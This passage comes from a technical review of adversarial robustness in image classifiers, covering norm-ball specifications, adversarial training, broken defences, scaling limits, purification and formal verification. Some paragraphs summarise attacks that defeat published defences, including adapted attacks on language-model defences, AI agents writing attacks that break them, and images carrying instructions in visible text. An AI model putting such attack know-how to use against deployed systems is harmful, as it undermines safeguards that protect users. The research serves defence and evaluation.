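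Gilmer, Adams and colleagues mainly object that the small-perturbation rule describes an attacker who hardly exists. Well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and can change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a filter that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down.

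An attacker can even submit unaltered images one after another until the model gets one wrong. This would take about eight tries on average against the robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined and about 200 against the best ordinary classifier, so by this measure the defence makes the system less secure.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, has written elsewhere that the norm ball "is not the real game". But he disagrees with his co-authors about how much weight to give errors on unaltered images. He thinks developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose a model accordingly. On CIFAR-10, the top robust model's clean accuracy is about six percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which presumably gets almost no attacked images right. The robust model would then make fewer errors overall if more than about 7% of the images came from attackers,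 provided their perturbations stayed within 8/255.

Defenders of the norm ball treat robustness within it as a minimum standard. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a model that fails to meet it is almost certainly vulnerable to realistic attacks, though they concede that meeting it does not imply robustness to them. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, also call it a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses.

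The test is useful even where there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search might find one quickly. A fixed perturbation ball also lets researchers make precise claims that others can refute. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers have since moved on to attacks on language models, where even defining success is harder.

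The minimum-standard argument is reasonable, but developers can train a model specifically for the test. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the norm ball as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, the best solutions came from optimising the test score directly and did not seem to carry over. The argument also assumes that every image in the ball belongs to the same class.

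### Balls that contain other classes

That assumption must fail if the radius is large enough. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, every value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at ε = 0.5 every image's ball contains the same uniform grey picture. Under the rule, that picture would need the label of every class. Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can do better than guessing at this radius. A classifier can be robustly correct only on images of the class it assigns to the grey picture, which make up 10% of all images if there are ten equally common classes.

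The contradiction can arise at much smaller radii. If two photographs with different labels are 2ε apart or closer, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so it would need both labels. By the distances Yang and colleagues measured, this happens in CIFAR-10 once ε reaches 27/255. Some published defences nevertheless aimed for robustness at ε = 32/255.

The rule can also be wrong without contradicting itself, because the ball around a training image may include pictures of another class that nobody has collected. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity: the network's answer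 changes although the true class does not. These two papers study excessive invariance, where the true class changes and the network's answer does not. With h(x) again for the label people give, an invariance attack looks for an image x′ in the ball with

f(x′) = f(x) but h(x′) ≠ h(x).

A classifier that always answers "3" is perfectly robust in the usual sense, but it is completely open to attacks that change which digit a person sees without changing the classifier's answer. A less extreme example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small perturbations, but it can also remove a faint stroke that people would use to tell a 4 from a 1.

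Tramèr and colleagues started from 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, a program searched for a similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then moved each pixel's value towards that digit's by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

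| Largest change to a pixel | Method | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The 21% is apparently based on the most common answer for each image. Jacobsen and colleagues got the same overall figure in their test at 0.3. They also report a stricter count, in which at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 digits. Even so, some images within 0.3, the standard radius for robustness on MNIST, had plainly changed class.

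Huan Zhang and colleagues had proved that their network keeps the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program altered at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but the specification required the wrong label for many of these images.

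It is less certain how much robust training itself contributes to the problem. Among the images relabelled at 0.3, the labels from Tramèr and colleagues' undefended network matched people's on 33%, while those from a network trained to resist changes of that size matched on none. But this comparison covers only about 21 images, and the undefended network in the 2019 test also matched on none. Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way at radii from 0 to 0.4. As the training radius increased, the networks' labels for the relabelled digits matched people's less often. Even training at radii below 0.1 produced fewer matches than no defence.

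Ordinary test scores do not reveal the problem because datasets contain cues that are robust but not part of the concept. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, and small changes hardly affect it. In a simple model from Tramèr and colleagues, the first number in each input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the class. The second is +1 or −1 and, in the tidied dataset, nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on the dataset and resists any change smaller than 1. But changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true class without changing the classifier's answer. Cues like the second number are the counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, though networks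 trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

Photographs pose a similar difficulty, especially under L2 distance, because erasing a small object changes few pixels. If an object fills 1% of a standard ImageNet input, and replacing it changes each of its roughly 1,500 pixel values by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, the L2 size of the change is about 19. A change of the same L2 size spread evenly over the whole picture alters each value by only about 13 steps out of 255. In one real photograph, removing a tennis ball took an L2 change of 23.2, while a barely visible change measured 24.3.

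### Why no fixed distance works

No choice of radius can solve this, even a separate one for each image, because the conflict arises within a single image. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a picture of another class. Usually some larger changes leave the class unchanged, as blurring the rose hip did. If the radius is smaller than ε*, the rule does not cover those larger changes, so a network can satisfy it and still misclassify the resulting pictures. If the radius is ε* or more, the rule requires a wrong answer for the picture whose class has changed.

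The argument proves that no radius can rule out both kinds of error. This trade-off is in the specification and need not hold for every network, because a perfect classifier would make neither.

The conflict would disappear under a distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. Given such a distance, one could classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled image of each class and using the label of the nearest. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides a suitable distance, which is 0 if the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

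Researchers had adopted the norm ball because they had no definition of the category, but a distance measure that made the norm-ball rule exactly right would itself define the category. Prototypes had raised the same difficulty, because the formula was simple and category membership depended entirely on the measure of similarity.

### Learned distances

Some researchers have replaced pixel distance with a measure learned from data. LPIPS and DISTS compare a neural network's internal responses to two pictures. DreamSim uses networks fine-tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Such measures can handle a slight shift or blur much better than L∞ distance.

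Learned perceptual distances are also computed by neural networks, and Muthukumar and colleagues report that all of them are vulnerable to adversarial attack. Mangal and colleagues warn that an attacker could search for an image that fools both the classifier and the distance network. If the distance network wrongly rates a barely visible change as large, the classifier can mislabel the changed image without violating the specification. If it wrongly rates a change of class as small, the classifier has to make an error to satisfy the specification. Engineers could still prove that a classifier meets the specification under such a distance, but they would also have to trust the distance network.

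Scores from these measures are therefore indirect evidence about what people see. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), capping the change to any single value at 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS distance of one ImageNet attack by about 68%. The paper claims that this reduces measured distortion, but not that people cannot see the changes.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second network. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. A perturbation's threat is the largest fraction of the distance to another class that it covers in any unsafe direction. For example, if the class changes after a distance of 10 in some direction, a perturbation of 5 in that direction has a threat of at least 0.5. A perturbation of 8 at right angles to that direction poses no threat along it. Large amounts of blur or noise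 can therefore count as safe, while a smaller change towards a picture of another class, like those made by Tramèr and colleagues' program, does not.

In tests on ImageNet, this measure separated safe changes from unsafe ones about as well as DreamSim. But the exact version requires the true class boundaries, which nobody has. The practical version estimates the unsafe directions from training images of other classes, so it depends on which images are in the training set.

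### What the rule establishes at small radii

The rule's assumption is much safer when ε is small enough. Mangal and colleagues assume that the true label stays constant within ε of every natural photograph and that photographs of different classes are at least 2ε apart. They prove that the share of photographs on which a network is both correct and provably stable is then a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack limited to ε. If that share is 60% at 2/255, no such attack can reduce the network's accuracy below 60%, including attacks not yet invented. Engineers estimate the share from a test set, so the estimate has sampling error. The guarantee failed for the MNIST network at 0.4 because people's labels changed within that distance.

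A small ball also lets researchers identify errors, such as labelling the altered sloth "race car", without defining the category or asking a person to judge the new image. A program can find such errors in millions of altered images, so researchers can use these images for training.

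## Training networks to resist perturbations

Every altered image within a small norm ball has a known label, that of the original image. Developers can therefore attack a network during training and train it to correctly classify the images that fool it. This method is called adversarial training, and the top networks on the RobustBench leaderboard all rely on it.

### A minimum over a maximum

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the idea in 2014 with one-step perturbations, and Madry and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2017. With w for the weights, the aim is to find

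min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of ℓ(w, (x + δ, y)) ],

where δ can be any perturbation in the norm ball. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, in which the weights stay fixed and the image varies. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network has to do well on the worst version of each photograph.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10. One step of training goes like this:

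1. Draw a batch of labelled images, for instance 1,024 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with projected gradient descent (PGD), starting from a random point in the ball of radius 8/255 and taking ten steps of 2/255.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and the original labels.
4. Move the weights slightly against that gradient and discard the altered images.

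The next batch needs fresh perturbations because the network has changed. Changing the weights in step 3 also changes which perturbation is worst, but a classical result, Danskin's theorem, shows that this doesn't affect the slope as long as the attack has found the true maximum. PGD only gets close to that maximum, so how well the training works depends on how good the attack is. Networks trained against a single-step attack sometimes learn to resist that attack but not stronger ones.

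The earlier example of cats and dogs described by two numbers shows how the procedure changes the weights. An attacker who can move each number by 0.02 turns a typical cat, (1, 0.01), into (0.98, −0.01), which the ordinary classifier, with weights of 1 and 400, labels "dog". For a cat, a training step raises each weight in proportion to its input, so training on the unaltered cat would raise both weights. On the attacked cat, the second, fragile number is negative, so the step lowers its weight while still raising the other. After many steps, the weight on the fragile number is close to zero. The ordinary classifier gets 98.7% of unaltered inputs right and 9% under attack, while the robust one gets 84% right in both cases.

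### Balancing two goals with TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a widely used variant, TRADES, in 2019. Write p(x) for the list of confidences that the network gives for image x. The loss is

ℓ(w, (x, y)) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of confidences are the same and grows as they differ more. The cross-entropy term is low when the network gives high confidence to the correct label on unaltered photographs. The divergence term does not depend on the label and is low when the network gives nearly the same confidences throughout the ball. Suppose the network is 90% confident in "cat" and 10% in "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and the attack changes this to 60% and 40%. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the divergence term adds about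 ten times as much to the loss as the cross-entropy does.

The loss is derived by splitting errors under attack into images that the network gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a wrong answer. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, Madry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, so it gets 12.9% of the test images wrong without an attack, and another 43.1% are too close to the boundary. For a TRADES network of the same design, those shares are 15.1% and 31.8%. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower than that of Madry and colleagues' network, and its robust accuracy is about nine points higher.

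Some of that advantage may come from when training stopped. In 2020 Leslie Rice and colleagues showed that robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through training and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training images. By stopping at the peak, they reached 53.42% robust accuracy with plain adversarial training, slightly more than TRADES, although their network was wider.

### The price of each attack step

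A rough count explains the cost. Running a network forwards on an image costs one unit of computing. Running it backwards costs about two, one for the slopes with respect to each layer's inputs and one for the slopes with respect to its weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes about three units. An attack step doesn't need the weight slopes, so it takes about two. With K attack steps, the cost relative to ordinary training is about

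(2K + 3) / 3,

or 7.7 times for ten steps. TRADES also has to process the unaltered images, which brings the cost close to the ninefold increase that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, found that most of the training can use a weak attack. They pre-trained a medium-sized network on shrunken ImageNet pictures, then trained it briefly on full-size ones with a three-step attack. Pre-training with one attack step took half as much compute as pre-training with three and gave the same robust accuracy, 52.5%. Such reductions in compute let them train a network with a billion weights on more than five billion samples. They estimate that using full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

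### Hidden gradients and broken defences

A defence can also raise the measured score without removing any errors, by leaving the attack with no useful gradient. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The misclassified images are still in the ball, and an attacker can find them with another method.

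Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 how common hidden gradients were. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. When a defence contained a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, they ran the real defence forwards but calculated the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step. When a defence made random changes to the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed warning signs of hidden gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step attack, or an attack that doesn't use gradients doing better than one that does.

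Several defences near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard failed stronger tests. Four published in 2019 and 2020 have clean accuracies of about 90% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%. Another, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer, scores 18.5% under the standard AutoAttack package and 7.4% under a more persistent version of two of the package's attacks.

Gradient masking still occurs among the top-ranked defenses on RobustBench. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, flattens small variations in the internal signals of a network that has already had adversarial training. This appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the flat regions also hide the gradient that attacks follow. RobustBench therefore reports results from a further attack that replaces the flattening step with a smooth function when calculating the gradient.

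| Network that MeanSparse was added to | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In all three cases, the modified network was slightly less robust than the original under the adapted attack, so the apparent gain was an artifact of the test used to measure it.

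Croce and colleagues try to keep such defences off the leaderboard. They generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Adapted attacks remain necessary, but they take a long time to develop, and RobustBench points out that nobody can standardise an attack that must differ for each defence.

As in 2018, recent evaluations have mostly found that defences that seemed robust fail against attacks adapted to them. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines a network's internal layers across many noisy, resized copies of each picture. Jie Zhang and colleagues soon found that the randomness and the combining step hid the gradients, and they reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% or less. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for language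 models, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Because this work needs an expert for each defence, researchers have begun to give it to AI agents. In a benchmark that Carlini and colleagues published in 2025, an agent received the paper and code for a defence and had to write a working attack. The best agent broke most of the simplified defences that people had written as exercises but only a small share of those from real research projects. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so agents can probably break more of these defences now. It will soon take little effort to properly test and break a defence that has only faced standard attacks.

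### Where accuracy stands

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure for MeanSparse comes from Bunzel's July 2026 survey, which notes that no model on RobustBench is newer than 2024.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
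| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, outside the leaderboard | ViT-g (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The ImageNet leader's score may overstate its robustness. The score was measured with AutoAttack on a network with MeanSparse, and an attack adapted to MeanSparse might lower it to the roughly 59.6% that an ordinary adversarially trained Swin-L reaches. Wang and colleagues report a much higher result without such an addition. They followed RobustBench's protocol, running AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images, but their result does not appear among the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel surveyed.

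Researchers use a perturbation radius of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable. A score of 71% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes at 4/255 does not show that ImageNet is about as hard as CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues reached their score while trying to find out why a "toy" problem had resisted ten years of work. One possibility was that the networks were simply too small. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

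L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and A, B, a, b and E are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they get. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are.

According to the fit, N and D should grow at about the same rate when the artificial data is good, and the previous record holder had used too large a network on too few pictures. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, while the old one, with 267 million, had reached 70.69%. The new record network was then trained with more computation, on 500 million samples.

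The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The record network from the same paper needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

To find out what caused the ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. The three people got about 64% right on average, about 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid, because they no longer clearly showed their original class. Many were unclear,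 but for 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

If people could correctly classify all the other 7,371 attacked images, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The match may be a coincidence, because the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any trained network and the human figure depends on which images happened to fool one particular network. Three raters from the research team are also too few to give a conclusive result, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge.

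The benchmark appears to be flawed for 727 of CIFAR-10's test images, or roughly 7%. The ball of radius 8/255 around each of these images seems to contain a picture that people would no longer give the original label, so the norm-ball rule requires a wrong or arbitrary answer there. Most of the network's errors are on other images. With the 727 images removed, its robust accuracy rises only to 79.49%, compared with 96.46% for people.

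Later work has not tested the ceiling, and nobody has beaten the CIFAR-10 record with a defense that survived an adapted attack. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no sign of robustness levelling off as they scaled up models and data. Under a 20-step PGD attack, robust accuracy rose from 52.5% for a medium-sized network trained on ImageNet alone to 68.2% for a much larger one trained with a billion captioned pictures from the web. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared existing models and found slower gains. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected pictures did better than others trained on far more.

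### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness can be in conflict however good the training is. In their example, one input has the same sign as the label 95% of the time. A large number of others lean towards the correct side by a tiny amount η. By adding up the faint clues, a classifier can be more than 99% accurate, but an attacker who can move every input by 2η makes all of them point the wrong way. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is d, its robust accuracy is at most

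(0.95 / 0.05) × d = 19d.

A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate on adversarially perturbed ones, while a classifier that relies only on the strong clue is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and can be about as accurate on perturbed ones.

The proof is sound, but it concerns data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, and real images may differ. Yang and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, show that images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at 8/255. On this view, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the training methods or a shortage of data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the definition of robustness is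 partly responsible, because it pushes a network to give the same output throughout the ball, even where the correct confidences would change gradually.

The leaderboard partly supports the critics. The current leader's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than that of Madry and colleagues' network, and its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher, so the early networks were far from any real limit. But there is still a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when the data and the network are held fixed. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied the emphasis on robustness while training two sizes of network on CIFAR-10. In both, more emphasis lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy.

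Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points when only exact design matches are counted. At least one of the 30 ImageNet models beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points.

Researchers have designed many training losses to ease the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own loss with nine others from the previous five years, all on CIFAR-100 with a small network. One of the nine, SOVR, reached 52.1% clean and 24.3% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 leader, a much larger network trained with 50 million artificial pictures, has 75.2% and 42.7%. More data and larger networks have apparently improved both numbers more than new losses have. Another approach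 combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. One such system has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which makes it more accurate on clean images but less robust than the CIFAR-10 leader.

The conflict is real for every method now in use, but nobody has shown that pictures of cats and dogs make it unavoidable.

### Why robust networks' gradients look like objects

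The gradient of an ordinary network's loss with respect to a photograph looks like static. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that a robust network's gradient tends to trace the edges and parts of the object instead. The mathematics of the one-step attack suggests why. For small changes, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|),

where gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i. Adversarial training therefore charges the network for every slope it has. A slope is worth the price only if the pixel value helps a lot to separate the classes, as values along a dog's muzzle might. Faint patterns spread over the background cost too much for what they contribute, so those slopes shrink and the visible structure remains. In the cat-and-dog example, the gradient is proportional to the weights, and training left a noticeable weight only on the number that a small perturbation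 could not reverse.

This also fits the finding by Gaziv and colleagues that perturbations built with robust networks can change what people see, while equally large ones built with ordinary networks hardly do. But gradients that look meaningful do not prove that a network is robust. Perturbations against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence also resembled the target class, even though the defence failed.

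They also do not show that a robust network divides pictures into the same categories as people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagree. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator until the two networks confidently gave its picture different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, until each of the 1,008 pictures had ten answers.

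Each of four networks matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures built to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50%, because whenever one network in a pair matched a person's choice, the other did not. The narrow range does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. Results from 17 other robust networks are better evidence because those networks had no part in making the pictures. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, since these pictures were chosen to be controversial.

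Hoak, Li and McDaniel also found only a weak overall link between a model's similarity to human vision and its robustness under AutoAttack. They scored 144 models on 105 tests, including measures of that similarity and of task performance.

### Changes that training did not cover

Adversarial training works best against the kind of perturbation used in training, but it also gives some protection against other kinds. Wang and colleagues trained only against L∞ perturbations. Their largest network correctly classified 70.4% of ImageNet images under L2 perturbations of radius 2 and 46.7% under L1 perturbations of radius 75. The previous best figures for networks trained this way were 56.2% and 33.8%.

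The weaker L1 result makes sense. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 numbers, an L1 radius of 75 changes each by only about an eighth of a step out of 255. But the same radius also lets the attacker change 75 numbers from black to full brightness, and training at 4/255 includes no changes that large.

The effect of adversarial training is less predictable for weather and blur. Croce and colleagues tested three robust CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network got 74.4% right, and the robust ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which may remove the strong, visible cues that robust networks depend on. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage, including noise and blur, but engineers who need a network to handle fog would still have to test for it.

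### Purification with diffusion models

Purification leaves the classifier as it is and cleans the picture first. The usual cleaner is a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to produce pictures by removing a little noise at a time. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues turned one into a defence called DiffPure. It mixes the possibly altered image x with random noise,

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

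and then runs the generator's noise removal on the result. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.9, the noise has a typical size of about 40 steps out of 255, which drowns a perturbation of 8. The outline of the animal survives, and the generator fills in plausible detail. The classifier needs no adversarial training, and nobody has to decide in advance which perturbations to expect.

Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But the defence is random and runs a long loop, and both make gradients hard to calculate. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked it with better gradients, averaged over many random draws, and its robust accuracy fell to around 50%. Their own improved version of the defence kept about 56%. Andre Kassis and colleagues later found mistakes in how earlier attacks had traced the gradient through the noise-removal steps, and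 when they fixed these, robustness dropped much further. They argue that the attack steers the generator itself, so the "cleaned" picture contains the details the attacker wants.

### Robust encoders for vision-language models

A vision-language model usually gets its view of a picture from an image encoder such as CLIP, so one can try to make only the encoder robust. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues did this without any labels. With E for the original encoder and E′ for the new one, they trained E′ to minimise

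max over δ of ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖²,

so that an attacked picture gets nearly the same embedding as the clean picture had before. Because the embeddings barely change for clean pictures, the new encoder can replace the old one in a finished model without further training.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains a CLIP-style encoder on perturbed pictures from the start, which raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 points over earlier robust versions of CLIP. The researchers then put the encoder into LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and made the model more robust still by also perturbing the pictures while teaching it to follow instructions. When they tried the same instruction training with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed, so robustness apparently has to start in the encoder.

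These encoders protect against changes of a few steps out of 255. The attacks on commercial models described earlier used changes of 16 steps, and a defence trained on smaller changes does not guarantee protection against changes that large. A robust encoder also cannot protect against a picture that contains harmful instructions in plainly visible text.

### Extra computation when the model answers

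Developers can also use more computation on each answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it responds, so it can compare a suspicious input with its instructions. In January 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that, without adversarial training, the success rate of many attacks on the company's o1 models fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. There were exceptions, particularly when the rules were ambiguous about whether a request was acceptable. Some attacks also worked by getting the model to reason less or to reason unproductively.

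Reasoning has helped less against altered images. It hardly weakened the attacks by Yuan and colleagues, who suspected that the error arises before the reasoning starts, when the model encodes the image. Tavish McDonald and colleagues had already found evidence for this in 2025. Longer reasoning made an open vision-language model only slightly more robust when it used its ordinary encoder, but considerably more robust once they had made the encoder itself robust.

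## Proving that a network meets a specification

A failed attack shows only that one search found no error. A proof rules out errors anywhere in the norm ball.

Programs that look for such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier takes a network and a specification of the form "if P(x), then Q(x, y)" and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the specification is true whenever it returns "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. Kohli and colleagues used a sound but incomplete method, which never proves a false property but sometimes fails to prove a true one. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) uses a slower but complete method, because only a complete method is certain to find any misclassification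 that exists.

### Interval bounds

The simplest sound method calculates a range for every number inside the network. Most units in an image network add up weighted inputs and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one unit calculates

ReLU(2a − 3b + 0.5),

where the norm ball allows the pixel value a to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The sum is smallest when a is low and b is high, which gives 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.4. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so the output is always between 0.4 and 1.4.

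The verifier does this for every unit in the first layer, uses the results as input ranges for the second layer, and continues to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network must classify every input in the ball as "cat".

These ranges are always correct, but they soon become too wide. Suppose the unit above gives the score for "dog", and the score for "cat" is ReLU(2a − 3b + 0.7), which lies between 0.6 and 1.6. The cat score is always 0.2 higher, so the network always answers "cat". But the two ranges overlap, and by themselves they allow the cat score minus the dog score to be anything from −0.8 to 1.2. The −0.8 combines the lowest cat score, which needs a = 0.4, with the highest dog score, which needs a = 0.6, and no image has both values of a.

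Each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that this compounding loss of precision often leaves the final bounds too wide to prove anything.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

A verifier can do better by keeping a formula for each unit as well as a range. In the example, both sums are always positive, so the scores are exactly 2a − 3b + 0.7 and 2a − 3b + 0.5. The first score is always 0.2 higher than the second, which proves the property.

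This works because both units are stable, meaning that ReLU either leaves every value in the range alone or turns all of them into zero. A unit is unstable if its sum can fall on either side of zero. To make both units unstable, lower the two constants by 0.9, and add 0.1 to the cat score so that the property still holds. If s stands for 2a − 3b − 0.4, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the scores are

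cat = ReLU(s + 0.2) + 0.1 and dog = ReLU(s).

The graph of ReLU now has a corner inside the range, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For a sum z between l and u, with l negative and u positive,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The dog score is then at most 0.5s + 0.25. With α = 0.5, the cat score is at least 0.5s + 0.2. The cat score therefore exceeds the dog score by at least −0.05. That is much better than the −0.4 from interval bounds, but it still falls short of a proof.

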